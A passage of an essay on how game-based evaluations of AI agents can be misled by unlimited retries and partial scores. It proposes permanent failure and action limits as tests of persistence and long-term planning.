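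The four players in the Gemini 4 team's Minecraft run died 605 times. If each had had only one life, the run would have ended with the fourth death. The win is therefore no evidence that the agents can avoid fatal mistakes. The death count doesn't prove that they couldn't have won with one life each, since they might have been more careful if death had been permanent.

Partial scores can hide the same weakness. In Temple Run 2, a running and jumping game in which a fall can end the attempt, the Apprentice system made 93% of the possible progress on average but succeeded in only 17.5% of attempts.

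An evaluator can also leave retries unrestricted but lower the score for them, as ARC-AGI-3 does with its steep penalty for extra actions. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* instead sets a hard limit of three times the length of the shortest solution plus ten actions, and restarting the level counts as one action. If the shortest solution takes 20 actions, the agent gets 70, which leaves room for a few mistakes.

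Persistence can't explain the top ARC-AGI-3 scores, since GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions as people did. But those games take people only minutes, so the agent doesn't have to keep a plan on track as errors accumulate over days. A long game with permanent failure or a strict limit on actions would test both efficiency and long-term planning. An evaluator could adapt Pokémon by ending the run at the first lost battle, though the game would also need an unfamiliar map so that the agent couldn't rely on a walkthrough.

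Persistence is also a useful ability, and agents don't always have it. In one real-time setting of LiveCraft, one of the four systems stopped after half an hour with 7.9 points. In another setting, it used the full ten hours and scored 43.4, about as well as the others. Epoch's models showed a similar weakness when they relied on their first attempts at research. A player who hasn't found the key can tell because the door stays locked, but a model that can't find the flaws in a weak first draft of a report will think the draft is finished.
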